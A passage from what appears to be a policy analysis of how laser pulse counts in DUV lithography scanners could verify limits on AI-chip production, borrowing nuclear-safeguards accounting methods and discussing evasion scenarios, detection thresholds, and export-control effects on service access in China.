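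Billing would be good protection against a customer trying to save money, but a government evading a treaty would have much more at stake. At Cymer's 2009 average of roughly $100,000 a year per laser, a 10% undercount would cost the maker about $10,000 a year, which it might attribute to ordinary variation in wear. On a busy immersion scanner today, a 10% undercount would leave out enough pulses for about 160,000 wafer passes. A chipmaker might not risk its relationship with a key supplier for $10,000, but a government that badly wanted more AI chips could accept much larger losses.

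Billing also gives the maker a reason to protect the count only where an undercount would reduce its revenue. ASML typically sells service under fixed-price contracts, and under such a contract an undercount costs the maker nothing directly. A maker that wanted to protect its count might still be unable to protect it from a state. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced governments will be the ones trying to defeat verification of an AI agreement, and nothing public suggests that either maker designed its counter to withstand them.

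The lack of well-known cases of chipmakers falsifying pulse counts is weak evidence that none has done so. Tolk and Zendel (2009) point out in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* that when nuclear inspection instruments have no protection against tampering, the only honest answer to whether anyone has tried to tamper with them is "I don't know".

### How nuclear inspectors treat an operator's instruments

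Tolk, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and Zendel, of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote about the closest precedent, nuclear safeguards. Under this system, the IAEA checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Large automated plants need expensive instruments deep inside the process, and the operator often needs the same measurements as the inspectors. Sharing instruments saves money and can reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. The standard safeguards agreement also requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid needless duplication.

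The IAEA shares them only under strict conditions. Its deputy director general for safeguards has to approve each arrangement, and the IAEA also requires authentication. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) defines authentication broadly as the process of verifying that a system is secure and that its data reflect what happened at the plant. A digital signature on the data is only one part of that process.

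| IAEA condition for a shared instrument | A laser's pulse counter today |
|---|---|
| A seal keeps the operator out unless an inspector is present | The operator's staff and the maker's engineers can reach the laser |
| The IAEA approves software changes and normally installs them | The maker and the operator decide on changes |
| The instrument signs its data before they leave a sealed enclosure | No public description of the counters appears to mention signatures |
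| Experts look for weaknesses, with the operator and its state as the assumed opponent | No such study appears to be public |
| The operator may have to declare its own figures before it sees the instrument's data | The operator can read the total at any time |

Tolk and Zendel assume an opponent that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on, and can make exact counterfeits of damaged enclosures. In the case of lasers, a large chipmaker already owns dozens it could practise on.

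The problem in the last row of the table may be the most damaging. Every measurement has some error, and an operator who knows the instrument's reading can adjust its declaration to stay within that error. The IAEA therefore holds back some data until the operator has declared. A chipmaker needs its pulse total for maintenance and could look at it before writing the log, then add enough plausible calibration work to make the log match the total. Frequent log submissions would leave less time to invent entries. The inspectorate could not realistically hide the total from the laser's owner, but it could withhold a second measurement, such as the time of each burst, recorded by its own instrument.

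The IAEA may still use data from instruments that do not meet these conditions. It may rely on the data if additional measures can establish that they are authentic. Otherwise, it may use them as additional information and check whether they are consistent with the rest of the evidence. A laser's pulse count belongs in this last category for now. Inspectors could use it to raise questions or support other evidence, but an inspectorate should not certify a fab's compliance on the basis of it.

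### Making the count more trustworthy

Stronger protection would probably require new hardware. Tolk and colleagues warn that it is difficult, if not impossible, to secure equipment that was not designed to be secured. At one nuclear facility, the builders left long sensor cables without tamper-indicating conduit, and installers later had to add several hundred metres of it at much greater cost.

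A small add-on might avoid redesigning the whole laser. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a Sandia device, the Enhanced Data Authentication System, which splits off the signal from an operator's instrument as close to the sensor as possible. It sends inspectors an authenticated copy of every byte without interfering with the plant. Sandia's team field-tested it at Springfields, a British nuclear site.

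A similar device inside a laser could count pulses from the light sensor's signal and sign a daily total. The seal would have to cover the sensor, the counter and any cable between them, but not the discharge chambers or most of the optics, so technicians could still do routine service. Once the device had signed a total, it would matter much less who ran the server. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation where authenticated data travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers. Nobody appears to have built such a device for an excimer laser, and it would need its own vulnerability study.

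The nuclear comparison has limits. The IAEA works under agreements that give it rights of access, and it tries to get involved while engineers are still designing a plant. No inspectorate for AI chips exists, and the lasers are already in place. Commercial secrecy would also be a bigger obstacle. Finch and colleagues chose a plant for packaging spent nuclear fuel partly because the operator's data on the weight and movement of items are unlikely to be sensitive. A fuel canister's weight also bears directly on what inspectors want to know, whereas a laser pulse is several steps removed from a finished chip.

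The laser count has an advantage over readings from nuclear joint-use equipment, where the parties are the IAEA, the operator and the state or regional authorities. A laser maker that bills by the pulse is an outside supplier, and it may hold years of monthly totals from before any agreement, when the operator had no treaty to evade. An inspectorate could compare those totals with the fab's output at the time to learn how many pulses its wafers normally take.

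## What a comparison could and could not detect

An inspectorate with an exposure log and a pulse count it trusts still has to decide how large a discrepancy between them to investigate. That threshold depends on how accurately it can predict the count from the log and how many hidden wafers would matter.

### The comparison step by step

To check one scanner over a chosen period, the inspectorate would:

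1. Subtract the laser's pulse total at the start of the period from its total at the end.
2. Sort the wafer passes in the log by their settings, such as scan speed and field layout, and calculate the expected pulses for each group.
3. Add an allowance for non-wafer pulses: a fixed number per wafer for adjustment firing, and a number for each calibration, gas refill or service visit.
4. Subtract the expected pulses and the allowance from the pulses counted. The remainder is the residual.
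5. Compare the residual with a margin chosen before anyone saw the data.

Suppose the log for one day lists 3,000 wafer passes at the settings of the immersion example, which should take 88.6 million pulses, and 1,000 with slower scans, which should take 33.7 million. The allowance for adjustment firing, at 600 pulses per wafer, and one gas refill, at a million pulses, is 3.4 million, so the expected total is 125.7 million. If the laser's counter rose by 128 million, the residual is 2.3 million pulses, which is 1.8% of the expected total and enough for 78 wafer passes.

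The pulse counts and the scanner log have to cover the same hours. If a clerk closes one day's log an hour late, the residual for a busy scanner shifts by about 4% of a day's pulses. The next day's residual would then shift by the same amount in the opposite direction, a pattern that undeclared wafers would not cause.

A negative residual, where the log accounts for more pulses than the laser fired, also needs an explanation. A technician may have replaced the laser's controller, or the operator may have logged wafers that never existed to leave room in the yearly total for undeclared ones later.

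### The parallel with missing nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison. The operator of a plant measures its nuclear material at the start of an accounting period, adds what arrives and subtracts what leaves. The result is the amount that should be there at the end. The operator then measures what is there, and the difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

**MUF = (starting stock + arrivals − departures) − measured final stock**

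In the analogy with nuclear material accounting, the exposure log corresponds to the calculated stock and the pulse counter to the final measurement. Nuclear inspectors worry about missing plutonium, whereas a fab's inspectors would worry about more pulses than the log accounts for.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes material in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powder or gas. Where inspectors can count items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. With bulk material, some MUF is normal because every measurement has an error. Wafers are items, but estimating their number from a pulse total is a bulk measurement, like estimating the number of coins in a sack from its weight.

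The IAEA lists the error it expects when the operator of a bulk nuclear plant closes its material accounts: 0.2% of the material for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a separate waste store. These values date from the 1970s and are based on operating experience at each type of plant. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for laser pulse counts.

The glossary also describes ways to cheat that would also work in a fab. An operator can remove an amount too small to distinguish from measurement error. It can also use what the IAEA calls "MUF tuners", which are entries such as discarded waste that bring MUF to a convenient value if nobody verifies them. A fab operator could use calibration entries in the same way, so the inspectorate should accept an allowance only for events it can confirm from service records or its own measurements.

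An honest plant can also have a worrying discrepancy. At a Japanese plutonium fuel plant, officials confirmed that missing material had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. A spokesman for the plant's operator said it had never expected so much to stay in the production line. Inspectors can find and measure plutonium dust, but laser pulses leave only physical traces that build up slowly, such as chamber wear, so an inspectorate would have to settle most disputes about a residual from documents.

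### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Public figures alone leave the number of pulses per wafer uncertain by about a third, which would make the comparison nearly useless. The inspectorate would first have to measure that number on the scanner itself. Two types of error would remain after that.

Random errors vary from one wafer or day to the next. For example, adjustment firing may take slightly longer before some wafers, or engineers may run more checks on some days. Over many days these errors largely cancel, and the error as a percentage of the total shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days.

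A bias shifts every result in the same direction. If the true figure is 29,800 pulses per wafer pass and the inspectorate uses 29,500, the residual will be about 1% too high every day, and collecting a year of data will not reduce the error. An allowance that is too small has the same effect. Measuring a few batches can remove most of a bias, but some will remain. The IAEA calls this remainder residual bias.

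Calibration can turn a random error into a bias. Suppose pulses per wafer vary by 2% from wafer to wafer. The average from 25 wafers would then typically be off by 0.4%, and the inspectorate would carry that error into every later comparison. With 400 wafers, the error would fall to 0.1%.

The inspectorate could estimate a constant bias from a scanner's past residuals and subtract it. But if the operator was already hiding wafers when those residuals were recorded, the inspectorate would also subtract the pulses used on the hidden wafers. Calibrating on batches that inspectors watch would be safer.

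Aging optics could gradually bias the comparison. If the lenses and mirrors pass less light as they age, the scanner needs more or stronger pulses to deliver the same dose. A log that records only the dose would not show this change, so the residual might rise even if every wafer was declared.

### Setting the threshold

A wider margin reduces false alarms but misses more violations. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard arithmetic for a test that looks only for losses. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they raise an alarm when material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds 1.65 standard deviations. A real loss must be twice that threshold, or 3.3 standard deviations, to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm.

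Even a good measurement can miss an important loss at a large plant. The IAEA's unit for a loss that matters is the "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If a plant handles 100 of these a year with an error of 0.5%, the standard deviation is half a significant quantity. A loss of one significant quantity over the year is then only two standard deviations, which the test would detect about 64% of the time.

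The same arithmetic applies to a busy immersion scanner. Cymer's old service interval of 30 billion pulses (Bp) every 7 to 8 months is equivalent to 48 Bp a year, or about 4,500 wafer passes a day. The table assumes a 1% random error in each day's prediction and, in the last column, a bias of typically 0.5% as well, but both percentages are guesses.

| Period | Wafer passes | Random error | Surplus passes detectable 95% of the time, no bias | The same, with 0.5% bias |
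|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 4,500 | 1% | 150 | 160 |
| 30 days | 134,000 | 0.18% | 810 | 2,300 |
| One year | 1.63 million | 0.05% | 2,800 | 27,000 |

The bias hardly matters over a day, but over a year it makes the smallest detectable surplus almost ten times as large. An inspectorate would therefore gain more from better calibration than from collecting data for longer.

### What one per cent means in chips

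At 48 billion pulses a year, an unexplained 1% is 480 million pulses, or about 16,000 wafer passes at 29,500 pulses each. The number of finished wafers this represents depends on how many times each wafer goes through an immersion scanner. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware) gives up to 34 patterning steps for 7-nanometre chips made with DUV multiple patterning.

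Other figures are compatible with that. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, says a modern 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps in total. About a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each on DUV machines, which makes 24 to 48 exposures for those layers. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites roughly 19 masks for a type of multiple patterning, but only up to the second layer of metal wiring.

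The table uses 34 passes per wafer and the largest chip, or die, that fits in one field. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 whole dies of that size, by a common approximation. The last column applies a 20% yield, the American Enterprise Institute's low-end figure for 5-nanometre production at SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

| Unexplained share of 48 Bp | Pulses | Wafer passes | Finished wafers | Large dies | Working dies at 20% yield |
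|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48 million | 1,600 | 48 | 2,900 | 570 |
| 1% | 480 million | 16,000 | 480 | 29,000 | 5,700 |
| 5% | 2.4 billion | 81,000 | 2,400 | 144,000 | 29,000 |

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast for any fab. With 24 passes per wafer instead of 34, the 1% row would give 680 wafers, and with 48 it would give 340. Yield is even less certain. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights expects low yields for large data-centre chips on SMIC's newest process, N+3, though yields on a mature process could be far above 20%.

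The table also assumes that one scanner prints every immersion layer, but a fab normally spreads a wafer's layers over several machines. If the operator divided the passes for 480 hidden wafers equally among ten scanners, each would show a surplus of only 0.1%, so the inspectorate would have to add up the residuals for the whole fab.

Summing across scanners also adds up any bias they share. In a fab with 40 busy immersion scanners, a 1% bias on all of them would equal about 19,000 finished wafers a year. Those wafers could hold 1.1 million large dies, of which 230,000 would work at a 20% yield. For comparison, the American Enterprise Institute reports that the Chinese company Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies for its AI chips in 2026.

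Whether such errors are tolerable depends on how many chips would be a serious violation, and AI agreements do not yet set a threshold like the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Suppose governments chose 10,000 working dies. At a 20% yield, that is about 830 wafers, or 840 million pulses. To be 95% sure of detecting those pulses on a single scanner, the inspectorate would need a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.5% of the scanner's yearly pulses. To detect them across 40 scanners combined, it would need a standard deviation of 0.013% of the combined total, which is 15 times smaller than the IAEA expects at a uranium enrichment plant. A large fab's yearly pulse total cannot plausibly be that accurate.

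### Yearly totals, daily totals and burst times

Records that cover shorter periods would make undeclared printing easier to detect, because the extra pulses would be a larger share of the period's total. Suppose the operator prints 1,000 undeclared wafer passes in one night, which takes less than four hours. These passes use 29.5 million pulses, or 0.06% of the scanner's yearly total but 22% of an ordinary day's. A daily comparison would almost certainly detect passes that a yearly one would miss.

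False alarms increase with the number of comparisons. Forty scanners give 14,600 daily residuals a year, so with a 5% false-alarm rate the inspectorate would investigate 730 false alarms. The IAEA generally sets the rate at around 1%, which would still mean 146. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would cut the number to about 20, but detection would then be 95% likely only if an operator hid around 230 passes in a day, instead of 160.

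An operator who ran an extra 70 passes a day, only 1.6% of the scanner's work, would rarely trigger a daily alarm. Over a year, the extra passes would total almost 26,000, close to the number that the yearly comparison would probably detect.

Nuclear accountants had the same problem. As Bonner and colleagues recount, some of them believed in the 1980s that monthly balances would always detect more than annual ones. Later work showed that an annual balance does better when someone spreads a loss over the year in the way that is hardest to detect. Frequent balances detect a sudden loss better and sooner.

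One solution is to keep a running score, known as Page's test. Each day, the inspectorate would divide the residual by its standard deviation, subtract a small fixed allowance and add the result to the score, resetting the score to zero if it fell below zero. With an allowance of 0.5, a scanner whose residual was 1.5 standard deviations too high every day would gain about one point a day and reach an alarm level of 5 in about five days, though no single day's residual would stand out. Bonner and colleagues describe running two such tests together, one tuned to sudden losses and the other to slow ones. A biased conversion factor would also raise the score every day, so the test would still depend on good calibration.

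**Burst times** would change the comparison more fundamentally, because an inspectorate with the start time and pulse count of every burst could recognize scans from their timing, as the controller in *Laser unit management system* does, without any wafer numbers from the scanner. In the immersion example, it would look for groups of 96 bursts of about 308 pulses each, with short, regular pauses between bursts and a wafer change after each group. It would then compare the number of these groups with the number of wafers in the log.

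With a burst record, the inspectorate could count wafers by their groups of bursts instead of dividing total pulses by an estimated number per wafer. Errors in the slit height or the allowance would then matter much less. One wafer missing from the log among 4,500 is 0.02% of the day's pulses, far below any realistic error in a total, but it could still appear in the burst record as a complete group of 96 bursts with no log entry. A busy scanner fires about 430,000 bursts a day, and a time and a pulse count for each would take only a few megabytes.

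Adjustment firing is the main source of mistakes. Its bursts may vary in length, while a production wafer normally repeats the same few lengths, so software could probably distinguish most adjustment firing from production. An operator could try to disguise undeclared wafers as adjustment firing by giving them irregular fields or pauses, but this would somewhat reduce speed and quality.

A wafer-like group of bursts also doesn't prove that the fab made a product. Alagna and colleagues exposed test wafers while deliberately varying the focus and dose. Engineers in a working fab do this too, and they sometimes strip the photoresist from a badly printed wafer and expose it again. The log should include all of these exposures. If the operator's version lists only wafers that went on to the next step, legitimate tests and repeat exposures will show up as surplus groups in the laser's pulse counts.

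### Deleted log entries

The check is best suited to detecting an operator who deletes wafers from the log but leaves the pulse count alone, because the residual rises by the number of pulses those wafers used. Daily totals should reveal a few hundred deleted passes on one scanner, and burst times could reveal individual deleted wafers and when the scanner exposed them.

Several innocent events would also produce a surplus of pulses. A software crash may have erased part of the log, or engineers may have recalibrated the scanner after a repair. An inspectorate could ask for the repair order, the replaced part and the names of the people on shift. Burst times would also help, since the bursts from a calibration should not look like those from hundreds of identical wafers.

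The size of a surplus can also suggest its cause. A laser firing nonstop at 6,000 pulses a second produces 21.6 million pulses an hour, enough for about 730 wafer passes. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour at the example settings uses only 8.1 million. A surplus that grew faster than printing could use pulses would therefore point to a laser test, unless the wafers needed unusually slow scans.

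### A scanner declared idle

The comparison is easiest when the log records no exposures. The expected number of exposure pulses is then zero, so an error in the number of pulses per wafer cannot create a false surplus, and the only allowance needed is for maintenance. Maintenance could not plausibly explain 4 billion pulses in a month from a scanner in storage.

Nuclear inspectors use comparable evidence for reactors. According to the IAEA, a neutron monitor outside a reactor's shielding can track its power level. At research reactors, inspectors can also measure the coolant's temperature and flow to calculate the power produced, which can reveal whether the operator used the reactor to make undeclared material. Either measurement can contradict a claim about how much the reactor ran, but can't identify the material.

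A small count on an idle scanner is harder to interpret. Technicians may fire the laser to test a new chamber, keep the laser in working order or prepare the scanner for sale. Ten hours of nonstop testing would use 216 million pulses, enough to expose about 7,300 wafers. The inspectorate could ask the operator to announce tests in advance, or it could seal the connection between the laser and the scanner so that exposing wafers would require breaking the seal.

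### An overstated dose

An operator could hide undeclared wafer passes and keep the residual at zero by overstating how many pulses each declared wafer took. If the log overstated the dose and the corresponding scan time by 5%, the declared wafers would appear to use 5% more pulses. In a year with 48 billion pulses, that would hide about 77,000 wafer passes. Neither yearly nor daily totals would reveal this, because the calculation would rely on the false dose and scan time in the log.

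Burst times would make it much harder to hide extra wafers by logging slower settings than the scanner used. The log would imply 323 pulses per field where the laser had fired 308, and the extra wafers would appear as extra groups of bursts. Without burst times, the inspectorate could choose a few wafers at random, watch the scanner expose them and check that the settings matched the log. The operator might use the slower settings only while inspectors were present, but each change of settings would reduce the scanner's output.

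High doses have legitimate causes too. A less sensitive photoresist needs more light, and a chipmaker may slow the scan to get smoother lines. An honest log with such settings would look the same in the totals as a false one. Comparing the logged dose with the dose the photoresist normally needs and with records from before the agreement would help distinguish the two.

### Both records altered consistently

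If an operator removes 10,000 wafer passes from the log and also lowers the count by 295 million pulses, the residual stays the same. Finer data would make this harder, because the operator would have to remove the right number of pulses from each day or cut whole groups of bursts out of the record. But two records can agree and both be false, so the inspectorate would need evidence the operator had not altered, such as a reading already in the laser maker's files, the electricity record or, for a very large change, the wear on the chamber.

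A forged count might agree with the log too well. Residuals from genuine counts vary from day to day because adjustment and calibration vary. If the residuals on one scanner suddenly became much steadier than those on similar machines, the operator might be calculating the count from the log. A better maintenance routine could have the same effect, so this would justify a closer look but not an accusation. A careful forger would add random variation to avoid producing such steady residuals.

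### Permitted wafers swapped for forbidden ones

Suppose an agreement allows a fab to make phone processors but no AI chips. The operator loads masks for an AI chip into the scanner, uses the same field size and dose, and logs the wafers as phone processors. The laser fires the number of pulses expected from the log, so the residual is zero for the year, the day and every burst. The comparison can't detect the substitution because a pulse count measures how much the scanner exposed and contains no information about the pattern on the mask.

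This swap is technically realistic. TechInsights found that SMIC uses its N+3 process to make a phone processor, the Kirin 9030, with DUV lithography. The same scanners could expose larger AI dies on that process, even if few of the dies worked. Chipmakers can also move machines between generations of chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, SMIC alone has more than a hundred DUV machines it could reassign this way, and Western governments do not know which generation each one is printing.

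A change of product might alter the number of fields, the dose or the number of passes on each scanner, and burst times could show these differences. But fabs routinely change products and adjust their processes. One large AI die can fill the same field as several phone processors, so even a careful comparison of field sizes might find no difference.

Scher and colleagues note that it is hard to tell a chip's function and capabilities from its outward characteristics. Pulse counts are even less direct evidence of what was made. To catch a swap, inspectors would have to examine the masks or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, sample the chips partway through production.

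## Which scanners the check could reach

The comparison works only for scanners whose pulse counts the inspectorate can obtain, and missing even a few could matter. With the 20% yield and 34 immersion passes per wafer assumed earlier, Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies would take about 133,000 wafers and 4.5 million passes. Three busy immersion scanners could complete those passes in a year, though a real fab would spread the work over more machines and would also need dry scanners and other equipment.

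### How many machines there are

Several thousand laser-driven scanners are probably in use worldwide. Cymer alone had about 3,500 lasers in the field in 2010, and chipmakers have bought many more since. The *Financial performance* section of ASML's annual report for 2025 lists sales of 374 DUV systems in 2024 and 279 in 2025. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, according to its *Strategic report*.

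ASML's DUV totals include some machines that use lamps instead of lasers. Immersion scanners, which matter most for AI chips made without EUV, were 129 of the 374 DUV systems in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90%, so an inspectorate could trace most of these scanners through one company.

The split between the two laser makers is harder to estimate. The Korean regulator's figures of 72% for Cymer and 28% for Gigaphoton describe the market in 2011, not all the lasers in use. The makers could settle the question by providing lists of serial numbers.

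For China, Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), a Chinese trade article, cites an estimate that fabs had acquired about 343 ASML immersion scanners by early 2026:

| ASML model | Estimated number in China |
|---|---|
| NXT:1970i and older | 45 |
| NXT:1980i | 270 |
| NXT:2050i | 22 |
| NXT:2100i | 6 |

The estimate adds up imports over the years, so it includes any machines that have since broken down or gone into storage. It leaves out dry scanners and any immersion scanners from Nikon. The total is consistent with the American Enterprise Institute's estimate of "several hundred". The fleet has grown quickly, and the institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the immersion scanners ASML shipped in 2024.

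Billing records would probably cover only a minority of these machines. Suppose 72% of the 343 scanners have Cymer lasers, and 35% of those lasers are under pulse-billing contracts, about the same share as Cymer had worldwide at the end of 2009. Cymer would then have monthly counts for about 86 scanners, or a quarter of the fleet. Both percentages are old and may not hold for China, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Service records would cover more lasers, but with less frequent readings.

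### Machines without an excimer laser

EUV scanners are one of two types of lithography machine that the method can't cover, because they use a different kind of light source. ASML, their only maker, sold 48 in 2025. It has never shipped one to China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

Pulse counts from DUV scanners could also help reveal chips made secretly with EUV. ASML says that DUV machines produce most layers in microchips, so the wafers would normally still have to go through DUV scanners, and the extra passes would add pulses. An inspectorate would need a different conversion from pulses to wafers for these chips, since EUV replaces many of the immersion passes.

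The other exception is i-line machines, which print coarser features with 365-nanometre light from mercury lamps. A lamp shines continuously, so it has no pulses to count. Its running hours would show roughly how long the machine was on, but not how many wafers it exposed. Many i-line machines are old, but ASML shipped a new model, the XT:260, in 2025. It is designed partly for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. AI processors are often packaged this way, but their circuits must first be printed on other machines.

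### How a laser drops out of the maker's records

The maker may be unable to observe a scanner even if it has a suitable laser. The table lists the main ways this could happen. The last two columns are inferences from how service and pulse counters work.

| Situation | What the maker loses | What an inspectorate could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The fab refuses a remote connection | Frequent, dated readings | Use readings from engineers' visits |
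| The service contract expires | Regular readings and often the reason to take them | Read the counter itself |
| Another company services the laser | Readings, and records of parts it did not supply | Get the other company's records |
| The owner sells the scanner | Possibly its location | Trace the serial number to the new owner |
| Export rules bar the maker from the fab | Visits, remote support and new parts | Read the counter, if the agreement gives it access |

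Scanners often still work when their first buyer no longer needs them, and ASML says many customers sell these systems. ASML refurbishes some of them itself, and a sale through ASML should leave a record of where the machine went. After a private sale, ASML might not learn the new location until the buyer requests parts, and a careful buyer could request them from someone else.

The laser keeps counting through all of these events, so a later reading of an unaltered counter would still include the pulses fired during the gap. The makers could take a final reading whenever a contract ends or a fab loses access to service, and compare the later reading with it.

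### What current export rules allow

Unlike the other causes, export rules could affect hundreds of scanners at once. They already restrict some service work in China.

ASML says it needs US licences to deal with certain Chinese companies and to sell or transfer US-origin items to them. US rules also limit the support that US persons, including American citizens and companies, may give to foreign-made equipment destined for advanced fabs in China. Cymer is based in San Diego, so these rules probably affect its lasers, replacement chambers and engineers, although ASML's description does not specifically mention light sources. Cymer may therefore have the least contact with its lasers at the fabs in China that are best able to make AI chips.

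**Netherlands.** Dutch rules require export licences for EUV scanners and some immersion scanners. Huxiu reports that the first immersion models began to require licences in September 2023, and that the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i followed in September 2024. The requirement now covers the most common immersion model in China, but it is not a complete ban. The Netherlands also has no general ban on servicing Chinese fabs' machines. Huxiu does not discuss lasers separately. A chamber shipped to China directly from Cymer in the United States would presumably come under American export rules instead of Dutch ones.

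Japan widened its controls on equipment for immersion lithography after talks with the United States and the Netherlands in January 2023, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The institute does not explain how Japan treats repairs, replacement lasers or chambers. Those details matter for Gigaphoton because its Japanese engineers are generally not US persons, so they may be free to visit fabs that Cymer's American staff cannot.

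### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act, a US bill that members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would go much further. It would give allied countries 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' products.

The MATCH Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the MATCH Act is one of three bills in the package. Huxiu expected votes around mid-December.

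A service ban could be broad. In an early draft of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), dated 27 March, "servicing" includes testing, diagnosis, calibration, repair, training and software updates, whether done in person or remotely. The draft does not mention reading a pulse counter. If an engineer took the reading to diagnose a fault, it would probably count as servicing, but a figure sent only for billing might not. The draft has no exception for arms-control or verification work.

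The draft does not name light sources or discharge chambers either, but it could reach them in two ways:

- **Across China.** The controls would apply to all immersion scanners and to any component that US agencies placed on the restricted list. To add a component under the general test, the agencies would have to find that no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. Lasers and chambers might meet that test.
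- **At certain facilities.** The draft would deny licences for nearly any item that the United States can bring under its export rules. That would probably include Cymer's chambers, and Gigaphoton's too if they contained American parts or depended on American technology.

The second group includes the fabs an inspectorate would most want to watch. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the office of the bill's House sponsor, lists all fabs run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The draft bill exempts existing fabs in China that belong to companies based elsewhere, so laser makers could still service their lasers there.

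Negotiators have since softened the servicing rules. According to Faisal, companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. This could make a large difference to the pulse count, depending on how often the government gave permission. The United States could also require the maker to record each laser's total as a condition of a licence, which might provide a way to collect the data. No published version of the bill is known to include such a condition. A Chinese fab might refuse it, and it would strengthen the suspicion that the laser makers work for the US government.

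An agreement might later need to reopen service links that the law had closed. Tom's Hardware points out that putting the restrictions in a statute would take the decision away from the Commerce Department, so only Congress could relax them. The restrictions in the March draft would have expired after five years, which would limit the problem if the final version keeps that clause.

### The argument over cutting off service

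Supporters of a service ban want China's existing scanners to wear out. The American Enterprise Institute argues that export bans on new machines achieve little if the old ones can run indefinitely. It says the scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months, often from ASML staff in China. It recommends working with the Dutch government first and using American control over parts and software only if that fails. Its examples of American technology inside Dutch machines include Cymer's light sources.

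The lifetime of a discharge chamber gives a rough idea of how soon a ban on parts could affect fabs. A busy immersion laser uses up a new chamber in about 10 to 18 months, based on the lifetimes makers advertise. A fab could last longer by using spare chambers, running the scanner less or accepting poorer performance. Huxiu, which is sympathetic to the Dutch position, agrees that a ban would do serious damage. Chinese fabs can handle routine maintenance, but they still rely heavily on the original makers to calibrate and repair the core modules.

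ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that the machines would keep running because other technicians would soon take over the repairs, and that the skills they developed would remain even if the policy changed. Huxiu adds that Nikon, Canon and Chinese equipment makers all have some ability to do this work, and that there is an active market in used machines and refurbished parts. Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects limits on sales to make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster.

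ASML has a large financial interest in the outcome. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, and customers in China accounted for 29% of total sales. Bank of America estimated that a complete ban on selling and servicing immersion scanners in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14% to 15%. Fouquet may be right about substitutes, but ASML's financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

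The Dutch government accepts export controls in principle and has applied them for years, but its main objection is to the United States setting the rules for Dutch companies. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable", according to Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States was asking allies to restrict equipment while still selling powerful AI chips to China. The American Enterprise Institute acknowledges that its proposals would cause friction with the Netherlands and probably Chinese retaliation, but considers this less harmful than letting China continue to expand its chip production.

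Neither side's published case appears to consider pulse counts, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A service ban would end most of the makers' readings at the affected fabs. It would also make wear weaker evidence, because unofficial repairers could fit chambers with unknown lifetimes or rebuild old ones without telling the original maker. If a Chinese company replaced the whole laser, the Cymer or Gigaphoton count for that scanner would end.

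The loss of readings is by itself a weak argument against a ban. No inspectorate uses the counts today, and an agreement could restore access to lasers that were still in place. A ban would also reduce chip production without China's consent, while a pulse count can only help to check limits that China has accepted. A stronger objection is that a ban would encourage the growth of a domestic service and laser industry, which would be hard to reverse. But China is already building its own equipment, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a ban would speed this up.

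Governments could reduce the conflict by barring engineers from replacing chambers or tuning scanners but still allowing them to read and photograph the pulse counter. However, the operator would have little reason to admit engineers who couldn't make repairs. A narrower ban that allowed basic maintenance in exchange for regular readings would be more attractive to operators, but it would also keep the machines running, which supporters of a ban want to prevent.

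### Chinese scanners and lasers

China's lithography industry could build a fleet of scanners that neither Cymer nor Gigaphoton has serviced. The American Enterprise Institute reported in April 2026 that SMIC had been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips and was using it with multiple patterning for 7-nanometre chips and possibly 5-nanometre ones. Tom's Hardware has named Shanghai Aishengna as the maker of China's first domestic immersion scanner, which may be the same machine.

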